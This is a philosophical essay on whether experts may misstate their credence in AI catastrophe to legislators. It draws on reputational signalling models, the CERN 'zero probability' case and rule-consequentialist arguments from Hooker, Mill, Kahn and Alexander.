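The model has an adviser, a listener and two meetings. At each meeting the world is in one of two states, which are equally likely. Here state 1 can mean that a risk is high and state 0 that it is low. The adviser knows the state, and says "high" or "low". The listener then chooses an action $a$, such as how strict a law to pass, and his loss is $(a-\omega)^2$, where $\omega$ is the state. A *good* adviser has the same loss as he does. A *biased* adviser always wants a stricter law. He can't tell which kind he is talking to, and starts out thinking each equally likely.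 (Morris allowed the adviser's own information to be imperfect. The simpler version used here, in which she knows the state, follows Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*.)

It helps to begin with the last meeting, when nobody has a reputation left to protect. A good adviser tells the truth and a biased one says "high" whatever the state. Let $r$ be the probability the listener gives to her being good. If she says "low" he knows that she is good and chooses 0. If she says "high" he allows for the chance that she is biased and chooses

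$$a = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

So a good adviser with a poor reputation can't get him to react fully to a real danger.

Now go back to the first meeting, and suppose the listener expects advisers to behave there in the same way. A biased adviser says "high" twice as often as a good one, so hearing it lowers $r$ from 1/2 to 1/3. Hearing "low" raises $r$ to 1. Here are the consequences for a good adviser who knows that the risk is high:

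| She says | His action now | Loss now | Her reputation afterwards | Expected loss at the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" (true) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| "Low" (false) | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The lie loses 0.89 now and prevents a loss of 0.08 later. It is worth telling if the later decision matters more than about eleven times as much as this one, which might be true if this is a routine hearing and the next is about a moratorium. As Morris points out, the adviser can care about her reputation simply because she wants her good advice to have an effect later, not out of vanity or ambition.

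In Morris's model, the listener learns the true state between the meetings. If he learned that the risk had been high, her honest warning would leave her reputation at 1/2, where it began. Assuming he still took anyone who had said "low" for a good adviser who had made an error, the lie would be worth telling only if the later decision mattered more than sixteen times as much as the first. With human extinction, nobody gets this confirmation, so the threshold stays at eleven times. Because the forecast is never scored, understating the risk is both more tempting and harder to punish.

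The listener can follow this reasoning too, so if the later decision matters enough, he will expect even a good adviser to say "low" regardless of the state. A biased adviser who also wants to be heard later will do the same, since saying "high" would now mark her as biased. The listener then learns nothing from "low" about the risk or the adviser. He chooses 0.5 and loses 0.25 in either state, whereas a good adviser who told the truth would have kept his average loss below 0.06. The good adviser has given up the chance to warn him without improving her reputation, which is still 1/2. Chen and Ishida therefore call the motive self-defeating.

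Something similar seems to happen among people who worry about AI. In the discussion that followed Muehlhauser's remarks, one participant suspected that some sceptics politely tell worried colleagues that the chance of disaster is worryingly high. Another replied that believers tone their views down for outsiders. If both are right, that statement might come from someone who privately thinks the idea is nonsense or from someone who expects such a disaster to kill them.

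Evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, considers facts that the listener can check and the adviser can't invent. Even good advisers will withhold such a fact if they care enough about their reputation and biased advisers are more likely to have looked for it. His remedy is for advisers to commit, before they see the results, to publishing them. An institute could likewise promise to publish its staff's estimates of extinction risk, whatever they turn out to be. That would stop it from burying an embarrassing figure, but the staff could still give false estimates, because nobody can check a credence the way they can check data.

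An adviser can also fear looking incompetent. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models experts who hesitate to recommend risky actions because visible failures damage their reputation for ability. Someone who warns of a 5% risk of catastrophe has a similar reason to worry. Her own number implies that the next ten years will probably pass without one, and many people will count that as a failed prediction.

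The pressure can also reverse. Chen and Ishida add a third meeting and a third kind of adviser, who always tells the truth. A biased adviser may now say "low" when it is true in order to pass for the honest one, and a good adviser can sometimes set herself apart by falsely saying "high". So a frightening number doesn't prove that the speaker is being blunt, because she might give it to show that she doesn't tailor her views to please politicians.

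Experiments support the idea that an audience changes what people say. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that college students reported different views on sensitive political subjects in public and in private, and that their public statements were less informative. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 percent. But these students were protecting their image among others on campus. An expert who wants to influence a later vote might distort her stated views more or less than they did.

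### Leahy and Alfour against tactical silence

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had talked to investors, politicians and AI safety researchers about pausing AI. They wrote that too many of these people privately thought progress towards human-level AI should stop, judged this infeasible, and publicly backed something milder while avoiding literally false statements. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because, in their view, hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying whatever your intentions. They call it lying for personal gain when the purpose is to gain influence.

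Their main example was the *responsible scaling policy*, a company's promise to adopt specific safety measures before it builds or releases more capable systems. They accused people who wanted a halt of praising these policies much more loudly than they mentioned the halt.

A critic answered that this isn't what most people mean by "lie", and that "mislead" would have been fairer. He also denied that it is dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars can argue for 15 because 15 might pass, provided she doesn't deny wanting 20 when the subject comes up. Similarly, a person could think an ideal society would pause and still sincerely support responsible scaling policies in this one. Another reader called this pedantic, arguing that everyone could see what the essay meant.

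The critic is right about the minimum wage, but an advocate who believes the risk is above 10% and tells a committee that it is 1% has misreported it, and no argument about second-best policies excuses that. Leahy and Gabe's complaint covers supporting a second-best policy, misreporting the risk, and staying silent. For a consequentialist, though, it matters very little what we call the conduct, since a false belief can do the same harm however the committee came to hold it.

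The essay's claims about consequences are therefore more important than its definition. Leahy and Gabe say that the habit made frank people look extreme. Frank people kept hearing that they were a minority even among safety researchers, and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also say that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used responsible scaling policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Suppose ten witnesses all believe the probability is 20%, but nine of them say 2%. The tenth, who says 20%, will seem ten times as worried as anyone else in her field, although her opinion is typical. This harms her and not the other nine, so they may well leave it out when they add up the effects of what they said.

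Leahy and Gabe propose that people speak up together, starting with two prominent organisations. These would announce that in a sane world all progress towards human-level AI should stop, and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat this, then any leaders who agreed, and the whole group would openly pursue a plan based on what its members really thought. Leahy and Gabe accept that honest individuals will lose influence at first. They ask whether people should be honest even if they believe it raises the chance of doom, and answer yes. But their reasons are all about consequences: lies have more side effects than the liar expects, junior people imitate their leaders, and frankness attracts allies. If those reasons are correct, honesty doesn't raise the chance of doom. Leahy and Gabe therefore give the tactical speaker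 grounds to doubt her calculation, but they don't say what she should do if it is correct.

The plan also depends on people secretly agreeing, and the essay's evidence for this is private conversations that outsiders can't check. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar accusation. He seems to think other people make milder statements largely because they worry about what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser doubts this, and thinks his own difference with Yudkowsky has more to do with how confident anyone can be about technology that doesn't exist yet. If many of the people Leahy and Gabe criticise are like Muehlhauser, universal candour would produce a range of sincere and fairly moderate numbers. These would still be useful to legislators, but they would not be the united call to stop that Leahy and Gabe hope for.

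### Soares and the evidence for plain speech

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, argued in 2025 that people should say plainly what frightens them about AI. He had noticed people who lay awake over superintelligence but talked to officials about terrorists using AI to make weapons, because that concern sounded more respectable. He thinks this is usually a serious mistake, and that the respectable concern is often no more persuasive. He also thinks that people who do mention their real fears tend to sound ashamed of them, and that listeners notice. If an advocate mumbles that there is perhaps a small chance of extinction and the legislator loses interest, the advocate has learned very little about how the legislator would respond to a confident statement.

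Soares does not recommend exaggeration, and he says nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. One commenter who rejects his book's thesis agreed with him about tone, and suggested that a more moderate person could say just as firmly that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Our advocate could likewise say firmly, "5%, and that is far too high."

A low number may even backfire. People are used to being told, often by someone selling something, that they should act on a tiny chance because the stakes are enormous, and they have learned to ignore this argument. Another commenter warned about this reaction, and Soares thinks that colleagues who fall back on "even if the chance is really small" do a lot of damage. If so, an advocate who lowers her stated probability from 5% to 1% to sound sensible may make her argument sound more like a trick.

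Soares's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He reports frank conversations with elected officials that went well, which surprised others present, and the book attracted endorsements that its supporters hadn't expected. These stories refute the claim that frankness always ends the conversation. They can't show how often it does, because officials who thought him mad had little reason to say so, and nobody gave the same official a milder version for comparison. A critic interpreted the central anecdote as evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them. The critic also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI systems had improved, in which case the same words might have failed a few years earlier.

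Soares and his critic also disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had wanted its supporters to write it, and present it openly, as a response to the danger of extinction. His critic thought that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Soares recalled telling people at the time that his advice would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he conceded that this memory might be hindsight. An advocate who cares about a single vote can accept all of that and still understate the risk.

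### CERN and the probability of zero

The best-documented instruction to understate a probability comes from particle physics. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a May 2007 New Yorker report by Elizabeth Kolbert, in which Jos Engelen, chief science officer of the CERN laboratory, explained that its officials had been told to say that the probability was zero, not that it was very small.

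Engelen's reason was that the public misunderstands small probabilities. Quantum mechanics gives a pen some chance of falling through a table, he said, but it never happens, and "not identical to zero" will give an ordinary listener the wrong idea. If he is right, "zero" may leave people with a more accurate belief than the literal truth would, because they may hear "one in a billion" as "it could happen". But the pen is a poor comparison. As *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* objects, the critics were worried about a particular object that a new machine might produce and that physicists didn't fully understand, not about the tiny quantum chance that anything at all might happen.

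Not giving numbers also helped CERN avoid an awkward calculation. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had said that the risk of disaster was no more than one in 50 million. With about 6.7 billion people alive, that corresponds to at most 134 expected deaths, and the collider promised knowledge but no practical benefit to set against them. The real risk could be far lower, but people easily mistake a ceiling for an estimate. The CERN theorist John Ellis later told colleagues that he had obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and didn't believe there was any risk. Ellis answered "Absolutely" when a member of the audience praised him for "very wisely" never pronouncing the word "probability".

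CERN officials could have answered anyone honestly by quoting the safety study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Probing the Improbable* (2008) praises the study for relying on several arguments, so that if one failed the others would still limit the danger. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar ones that came to rest inside the Earth without destroying it. If, against all expectation, they were both stable and neutral, astronomical evidence implies that they would grow very slowly.

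*The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces how the wording grew stronger as it moved up the organisation, with the danger going from insignificant in the study to inconceivable in the report of CERN's safety group, and then to impossible in the review by its policy committee. Each step made the machine sound safer without adding any evidence. A claim of zero risk also leaves no room for physicists to be wrong. In 1999 they declared that existing accelerators had far too little energy to make black holes, and new theories contradicted them within a few years.

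The instruction became public more than a year before the collider started, and the project still went ahead. But CERN also had strong arguments that outsiders could examine. The advocate has no comparable proof that AI is safe or dangerous, so listeners who caught her misreporting would have less evidence to rely on.

### How understating differs from overstating

An understatement is harder to expose than an overstatement. If the advocate tells a committee 1% and a leaked message shows that she believes 5%, she can say that 5% was her independent impression and that she had adjusted it for other people's views, as Hinton does. That would be false, but difficult to disprove. Opponents of her bill also have little reason to look for evidence that she is more worried than she admits. But if they find it, they can say that the modest bill is a first step towards the ban she secretly wants.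 Exposure may therefore be unlikely but very damaging.

Self-interest is also harder to separate from the public good when someone understates a risk. A high number can bring fame or donations, but a low one often protects the speaker's job, her access to ministers and the value of her shares. CERN's officials, for example, wanted to run their collider. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the related complaint that theoretical physicists and administrators had themselves developed the criteria for deciding that an earlier machine at the Brookhaven laboratory was safe enough. An act consequentialist doesn't condemn a lie just because the liar profits from it. But someone whose career depends on seeming moderate will find it easy to believe that moderation also saves the most lives, so she should put less trust in her estimate of the benefits.

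Finally, the case for understating fails if the legislator would have believed the honest number. He then supports only the measures that a 1% risk justifies, but he might have supported five times as much. An advocate who always says 1% will never learn whether legislators would believe 5%, because she never tries it. She could find out by giving the real figure to a few legislators whose votes she doesn't need.

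## The reply from rule consequentialism

So far the advocate has asked what would happen if she misreported her credence to one legislator. A rule consequentialist asks which rule for answering questions like the legislator's would have the best consequences if everybody learned it, and thinks she should follow that rule even if breaking it today would save more lives.

### Hooker's theory

Brad Hooker gave the theory its best-known modern form in his book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Driver (2002), in a review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes his full definition, which amounts to this:

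- An act is wrong if and only if the best code of moral rules forbids it.
- The best code is the one with the greatest expected value, supposing that the overwhelming majority of each new generation, everywhere in the world, internalises it.
- Value here means well-being, with some priority for the people who are worst off.
- The costs of getting people to internalise a code count against it.
- If several codes tie for best, the one closest to conventional morality decides what is wrong.

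Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains that a person has internalised a rule only if it shapes her motives and dispositions, so memorising it is not enough. Someone who has internalised a rule against lying feels reluctant to lie, and guilty afterwards if she does.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism*, Hooker suggests 90% as a reasonable figure for the overwhelming majority, while admitting that any exact figure is a little arbitrary. He wants a figure near 100% because morality is for everyone, but below 100% because a code that everyone kept would have no use for rules about punishment. He considers new generations to avoid protecting bad rules merely because people would find them hard to unlearn. For example, if a society has brought people up to think that women should serve men, the difficulty of changing their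 minds is not an argument for sexism.

The burden of teaching a code can change which code is best. In the encyclopedia's example, a complicated code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But the burden of teaching it is 7 units, compared with 1 for the simple code, so the simple code is better overall by 1 unit. Every exception to "don't lie" therefore has to do enough good to outweigh the added burden of teaching it.

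### Four rules for stating a probability

Suppose that legislators regularly ask specialists for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that everyone knows which rule the specialists follow. Here are four candidates:

1. Always state your credence.
2. State your credence or decline to answer.
3. State whatever number will do the most good.
4. State your credence unless a falsehood would prevent a disaster.

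To compare them, imagine 100 specialists. Eighty believe the probability of catastrophe is 5% and twenty believe it is 20%, so the average is 8%. All of the twenty support the advocate's safety bill. Of the eighty, sixty support it and the rest oppose it. Assume that nobody would state more than 20%, because a higher number would sound absurd.

If the specialists must always state their credences, a legislator who hears "20%" knows that the speaker believes 20%. But a duty to answer every time is demanding. A civil servant may have promised to leave such questions to her minister, and a researcher who has never thought about the matter would have to make up a number.

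If they may also decline, "20%" still means 20%, but the legislator may get a skewed picture of the whole group. If half of the people who believe 20% decline, the answers he hears average 6.7% instead of 8%. He can allow for this if he knows that worried people tend to decline, and he can at least see that ten people haven't answered.

If everyone states whatever number will do the most good, the sixty supporters who believe 5% will say 20% to a legislator who under-reacts, and the twenty opponents may say 1%. He then hears "20%" from eighty people whose average credence is only 8.75%. He learns much about who supports the bill but hardly anything about the risk. The twenty who really believe 20% have no way to show him that they mean it.

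| Rule that everyone knows the specialists follow | Average credence of those who say "20%" | What he can infer from a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always state your credence | 20% | Nobody refuses |
| State it or decline | 20% | Little, unless he knows why people refuse |
| State whatever does most good | 8.75% | The speaker thinks silence will do more good |
| State it unless a falsehood would prevent disaster | From 8.75% to 20%, depending on how people understand the exception | Little, unless he knows why people refuse |

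According to Driver, Hooker raises a more general version of this worry. He argues that if people had only the one rule "Maximize the good", others would eventually find out, and nobody could rely on anyone to keep an agreement or leave their property alone. Not every consequentialist agrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who have denied that trust would break down. Lewis argued that truthfulness can sustain itself. If you expect me to tell you the truth, and we both want you to have accurate beliefs, then telling you the truth usually does the most good. That seems right for two friends arranging to meet. But the advocate wants to overstate the risk because she thinks an accurate belief will lead the legislator to vote the wrong way, so Lewis's argument gives her no reason to be truthful.

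The rule that lets people decline to give a probability looks best among those without a disaster exception. Under it, legislators can rely on the numbers they hear, and nobody has to give one. It is also close to ordinary morality, which forbids lying but doesn't oblige us to answer every question. The remaining question is whether a disaster exception would improve it.

### Mill on exceptions to truthfulness

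John Stuart Mill faced the same issue in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that even an unintended departure from the truth somewhat weakens people's trust in one another's word, and that nearly all social well-being depends on that trust. A lie that looks useful at the moment is therefore usually not useful. But he added that every moralist admits exceptions. The main one is when withholding a fact would save someone from great and undeserved harm, and the only way to withhold it is to deny it. His examples are keeping information from a criminal and bad news from someone dangerously ill.

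Mill said that the exception ought to be "recognised, and, if possible, its limits defined", so that people would not stretch it and it would weaken their reliance on each other's word as little as possible.

The advocate's lie fits this badly. Mill's exception protects people who need to hide something, and she can hide her credence by declining to answer. She wants to make the legislator believe something new. She also can't let him recognise the exception, because he would stop believing her number. (Whether morality has to be public in general is the dispute between Hooker and Sidgwick's defenders.)

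One of Mill's own examples has the same weakness. If everyone knows that doctors deceive the dangerously ill, a patient won't take much comfort from hearing that he will recover, even if it is true. A criminal may also know that people lie to criminals, but it does no harm if he stops trusting them. So it matters a great deal whether the listener's trust is worth keeping. The legislator's is, since somebody may one day need to warn him of a risk that really is 20%.

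### The disaster clause

Hooker's code contains an exception that looks much more generous than Mill's. Alongside the rules against lying, stealing and so on, it has a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking the other rules. As Driver notes, this is why a follower of Hooker needn't tell a murderer where his victim is hiding.

This *disaster clause* seems to permit the advocate to lie about catastrophe. Human extinction is clearly a disaster, and lying is one of the less serious things a person might do to prevent it. The clause is also a requirement as well as a permission. Hooker limits how much people must sacrifice under it, but Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, notes that Hooker allows for extreme sacrifice when nothing else would save a significant proportion of humanity. If the clause covers the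 advocate's lie, she may have to tell it even if exposure would end her career.

The disaster does not have to be very large either. Hooker holds that the necessary size depends on the rule, so a smaller disaster is needed to justify breaking a promise than to justify seriously injuring someone. Woollard discusses a case by the philosopher Leonard Kahn in which a demon will torture 8 million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. Obviously John should lie. Kahn then reduces the number of victims one at a time and asks when the threat stops being a disaster. Woollard answers that John should lie to save even one Londoner, unless there is something special about the lie.

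Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, wanted to give the clause a principled basis. He argued that every plausible moral theory needs a similar clause, and that rule consequentialists can define "disaster". On his definition, as Woollard quotes it, a situation is a disaster if and only if allowing everyone to break a rule, when there is no other way to prevent that situation, would do more good than not allowing it.

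On Kahn's definition, the advocate has to ask what would happen if everyone in her position could misreport, rather than how terrible extinction would be. If legislators could then no longer trust the numbers they rely on, extinction isn't a "disaster" in the sense that would release her from the rule. The word is only a label for situations in which it is best to let people break the rule, so this conclusion is less absurd than it sounds. Letting people lie to demons does little harm, because demons, unlike legislators, don't use testimony to decide how to protect the public.

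Woollard accepts Kahn's general approach but thinks he leaves out the cost of getting people to internalise the code. She argues that, because of this cost, the best code is unlikely to specify an exact number of tortured Londoners, since people would struggle to see a great moral difference between $n$ victims and $n-1$. They would have the same trouble with a code on which pain mattered more on Tuesdays. In some cases it will be indeterminate whether someone may break the rule. Woollard suggests that it may then be wrong to blame him, though he should perhaps feel some regret.

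Woollard contrasts this with a speed limit, where an exact number helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes punishment fairer. Few people ever face the demon, so nobody needs a precise rule to stop them lying to him too readily. Witnesses at hearings are more like drivers, because many people give probabilities of catastrophe, they do so often, and they are strongly tempted to adjust the numbers. Her reasoning therefore gives a good case for a precise rule against misreporting, even if the disaster clause is vague elsewhere. The rule wouldn't seem arbitrary, as the one about Tuesdays does, because people can easily understand why they mustn't raise false alarms.

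### Small changes in the probability of disaster

John's lie will certainly save the Londoners, whereas the advocate's will probably change nothing. Suppose she is a careful liar with only a 2% chance of exposure. On the earlier figures, her lie raises the bill's chance of passing by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for her best honest testimony. The extra 1.5 points are worth 60,000 expected lives. But the bill reduces extinction risk by only 0.05 percentage points, so lying instead of testifying honestly reduces the probability of extinction by about 1 in 133,000. It is unclear whether so small a reduction counts as preventing a disaster.

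Some of Hooker's writing suggests that the clause does not cover the advocate. He says it outweighs the rule against lying only where lying is the only way to prevent disaster, and he has in mind cases in which breaking the rule would prevent the disaster and keeping it would not. On a strict interpretation this excludes the advocate, because the number she gives will almost certainly not affect whether the world survives. But this interpretation excludes too much. If a murderer has a one in three chance of finding his victim without help, lying to him doesn't guarantee that she will live, but surely we should still lie.

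In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker says that the clause applies only when the difference in expected value is very much larger than the slight one that would satisfy an act consequentialist. He doesn't say how much larger. But if one tortured Londoner is enough to justify a lie, 60,000 expected lives must be more than enough. The clause would then cover far less important lies too, and almost anyone who works on a large enough risk could lie whenever it helped. For example, if a fundraiser at the advocate's institute exaggerates to a donor, and the donation raises the bill's chance of passing by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the exaggeration saves 400 expected lives.

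We could instead require some minimum reduction in the probability of disaster, say 1 in 100,000. The advocate's lie to one legislator would not meet that minimum. But if she could lie to a second legislator with the same effect, the two lies together would reduce the risk by about 1 in 67,000. The clause would not cover either lie by itself, but it would allow or even require her to tell both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a similar pattern in theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others. He argues that when it is uncertain whether such a reason applies, these theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical. Hooker's clause doesn't have infinite weight, so it can avoid some of these problems, but any rule that overrides the others needs an account of how to treat small chances.

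The best answer available to a rule consequentialist is that he doesn't have to settle this by studying the word "prevent". The clause is itself a rule, and he can ask which version of it would do most good if people internalised it. A version for clear emergencies, in which breaking a rule will very probably save people and nothing else will, is easy to teach and rarely comes into play. A version that also covers any tiny change in the chance of a huge disaster would come into play all the time. Its users would have to multiply two numbers that they can barely estimate. (Their bad judgement is a large part of the case for two-level consequentialism.)

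### If every sincere alarmist may invoke the clause

The generous version of the clause covers any witness who believes that a disaster threatens and that a false number would help avert it. That includes the sixty supporters of the bill who believe 5%, and the lobbyist who says 0.1% because he fears delays to new medicines. For extinction, the fourth rule then works like the third, under which the people who said "20%" had an average credence of 8.75%. The fourth rule would still forbid false numbers about things that nobody regards as a disaster, such as next year's wheat harvest.

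Legislators who know about the clause will discount what witnesses tell them, which could lead to many deaths. The bill discussed earlier would cause 10 million deaths. It is worth passing if the risk is 20%, when it saves 16 million expected lives, but not if the risk is 5%. Suppose that the risk is 20% and that a witness with excellent evidence tells a legislator so. If witnesses never misreport, he believes her and votes for the bill. If he knows that witnesses are all allowed to invoke the disaster clause, and can't tell her from the rest, he treats her "20%" as 8.75%. He then expects the bill to save only 7 million lives, so he votes against it. Her warning fails because other people had permission to exaggerate, and the result is a net loss of 6 million expected lives.

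So preventing disaster itself gives a rule consequentialist a good reason to stop the clause from covering misreported probabilities. This depends on how legislators would react. If people were so bad at noticing exaggeration that they still believed "20%" after the permission became common knowledge, the permission would do much less harm. But Hooker's test assumes that nearly everyone, including the legislators, has internalised the code, so they would know about the exception from their own moral education.

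### Rule worship and collapse

The last few paragraphs are about permitting everyone to misreport. The advocate can reply that she isn't giving anyone permission to do anything. She is one person at one hearing, and she estimates that honesty will lead to 60,000 more expected deaths.

J. J. C. Smart objected to rule consequentialism in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Suppose that keeping a rule has the best results in 99% of cases, but someone has worked out, impartially and correctly, that breaking it would have better results in her case. Smart thought it monstrous that she should keep the rule anyway, and called this "superstitious rule-worship". David Lyons raised a different objection in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If breaking a rule would do more good in some situation, then a rule with an exception for that situation seems better than the original.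 If we add an exception for every such situation, the amended rules end up requiring exactly what act consequentialism requires. Arneson (2005), in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, recalls that many philosophers thought the flaws found by Smart, Lyons and their contemporaries were decisive, and Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, still discusses both objections.

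Hooker replies to Lyons that we should judge a code by the results of people accepting it, not merely complying with it. People who accept a code with endless exceptions have to learn them all, and everyone else knows that these people are ready to add more. According to Driver, Hooker asks how much confidence we would have in people we knew to accept such heavily qualified rules.

The advocate's rule could be easy to teach, since "don't misreport a probability, unless your listener would under-react to the truth" takes only a moment to learn. The loss of confidence is a much better objection to it. She could try to narrow the exception to people whose lie will never come out, who are right about the risk and who are speaking to a legislator who can't be persuaded honestly. Kahn's test might then seem to favour letting everyone in that situation lie. But people can't reliably tell whether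 they are in it, and many who aren't will think they are. The legislator can't tell either, so he would have to discount what any of them told him.

Smart's objection is harder to answer. Rule consequentialists usually reply that, because of the disaster clause, they won't follow a rule when doing so would lead to disaster. Someone who has just argued that the clause shouldn't cover the advocate's lie can't give that reply. Woollard also discusses a question from Arneson: if it is irrational and wrong to follow the code when this leads to disaster, why not when it leads to a near disaster? The advocate might ask the same about 60,000 expected lives.

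Hooker also replies to the charge that it is incoherent to forbid an act that would do the most good. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* argues that almost nobody has stated this charge precisely enough. Hooker says the prohibition would be incoherent if rule consequentialists were committed above all to maximising the good, but they needn't be. They can want to act in ways they can defend impartially, and think that following the best rules achieves this. His own argument for the theory is that it fits our considered moral beliefs better than its rivals and explains them with a single impartial principle.

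How convincing this is depends on why someone became a rule consequentialist. If they did so because they think only consequences matter, Smart's objection still applies in full, and they need another reason to think the advocate's calculation is wrong. If they did so because the theory fits their moral beliefs, they can consult those beliefs about this case. Suppose a terrorist will release a deadly plague unless the advocate says "20%" on television. Nearly everyone thinks she should say it. The emergency version of the clause also requires this, and legislators won't trust ordinary testimony any less because of it. At an ordinary hearing, where a lie would slightly improve a bill's chances, far fewer people are likely to feel she must lie, so the rule doesn't conflict with common moral belief in the same way.

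Driver isn't persuaded that this makes Hooker's theory better than a sophisticated act consequentialism that uses rules of thumb. She thinks Hooker's theory will appeal mostly to people who feel that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

### When other people already break the rule

Hooker's code is the best one for a world in which about 90% of people accept it, but the advocate doesn't live in that world. If half of the witnesses at her hearing are already misreporting, it isn't obvious why she should follow a rule that would be best if they weren't. Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, calls this the ideal world objection. The objection is that a rule that works very well when everyone follows it can be a terrible guide when some people don't.

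Lyons thought it unfair to demand that people follow a burdensome rule that others ignore. As Hooker reports, Douglas Portmore has argued more recently that if keeping a burdensome rule won't lead anyone else to keep it and won't do any other good, there isn't sufficient reason to keep it. Derek Parfit answered that the best rules should work well at many different levels of acceptance, and would include one against making sacrifices that do no good.

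Parfit's rule would release the advocate only if her honesty were completely useless, which is unlikely. If one in ten of the specialists who believe 5% say 20% instead, and everybody else is honest, the legislator hears "20%" from 28 people, 20 of whom mean it. The average credence of those 28 is 15.7%, so their reports are still very informative. Even when sixty people overstate, one more honest witness adds a report of "5%" and slightly raises the share of "20%" reports that are sincere.

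It also matters how the other witnesses break the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, in a later revision, credits Holly Smith with the point that we can't assess a code accepted by 90% of people without knowing what the other 10% accept. A legislator can subtract something from every high number if the dishonest witnesses all overstate, but correcting for them is harder if some understate. Some philosophers now judge a code by what would happen if we taught it to everyone, partly to avoid choosing a percentage. They expect that some people would learn it badly or not at all. On this approach, widespread exaggeration counts against teaching honesty only if it shows that the teaching can't work.

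In an extreme case, exaggeration might be so common that legislators divide every number by four. The advocate would then convey her credence of 5% more accurately by saying "20%", and arguably she wouldn't be misreporting, since her listeners wouldn't take 20% for her credence. But this works only if everybody shares the convention, and a newcomer to the committee or a member of the public watching at home would take the 20% literally.

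### Alexander's search for a binding norm

The writer Scott Alexander took up a closely related question in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). He uses *deontological bar* to mean a hard rule that people shouldn't break even to improve the world. A dispute among people who worry about AI prompted the essay. Some of them work with the AI companies they consider least irresponsible, others campaign for a pause, and each group is nervous that the other is doing something no good result could justify.

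Alexander begins with the rule against assassinating elected leaders, which nearly everyone accepts. A would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. But even if he is a brilliant forecaster, many more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than are, and the only stable arrangement is for all of them to refrain. Almost the same reasoning applies to an advocate who would misreport the probability of a catastrophe.

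Alexander then looks for a general test. The first one he tries is to act as if your principle would become a universal law. This rules out assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did so. Next he tries "don't be the first to defect from a norm that is generally working". This allows Ukraine to keep its army, because other countries have armies too. He recognizes that people who want to break a norm will seize on any sign that it has stopped working, and admits he doesn't know how to prevent this except by common sense.

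That test fails when Alexander applies it to himself. It would permit him to spread misinformation on his blog if it did good, perhaps by exaggerating the benefits of an excellent charity, because there is clearly no working norm against mild misinformation online for him to be the first to break. Yet he still thinks he shouldn't do it. His final proposal is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down in such a way that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Under this rule, Ukraine can have an army, since without one it would lose to an enemy that has one. Alexander still can't spread misinformation, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him in particular and he won't automatically lose if he stays honest.

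He admits that his position has a weak point, which is that he can't say how large a loss would release him. He thinks it wouldn't be enough to learn that dishonest rivals were taking 10% of his subscribers, or 10% of his political causes' votes and donations, and he isn't sure that any loss would be.

The advocate has a better excuse than Alexander does, because the lobbyist who says 0.1% is speaking to the same legislator about the same bill, and his false number works against the advocate in particular. But she can answer him in ways that Ukraine can't answer an invasion. She can ask how he arrived at 0.1%, or show that his company's own staff believe the probability is higher. She may still lose the vote, but she can defend her position honestly.

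Letting people lie to those who lied first also has a practical problem. She would have to know that the lobbyist was lying, not just that his number was far from hers. Huang, for example, may sincerely believe his figure of zero, even if Hinton suspects otherwise. If sincere disagreement looks like dishonesty to each side, both sides will soon misreport under a rule that allows retaliation, even if neither lied first.

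### Whether the bar depends on what the speaker believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that his examples omit a condition about what the actor believes. A bar on working for an AI company, for instance, could apply only to someone who believes the company is likely to cause terrible harm. Without such a condition, the reply argues, the supposed bar is just consequentialism in disguise. It adds that people should be careful about accusing each other of breaking bars, and that if the real complaint is someone's false beliefs about AI, it is better to say so.

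The rule against misreporting already works like this, since it concerns only whether a number matches the speaker's credence. The discussion below the reply includes a similar example by the same author, in which two people make the same false statement but only one knows it is false.

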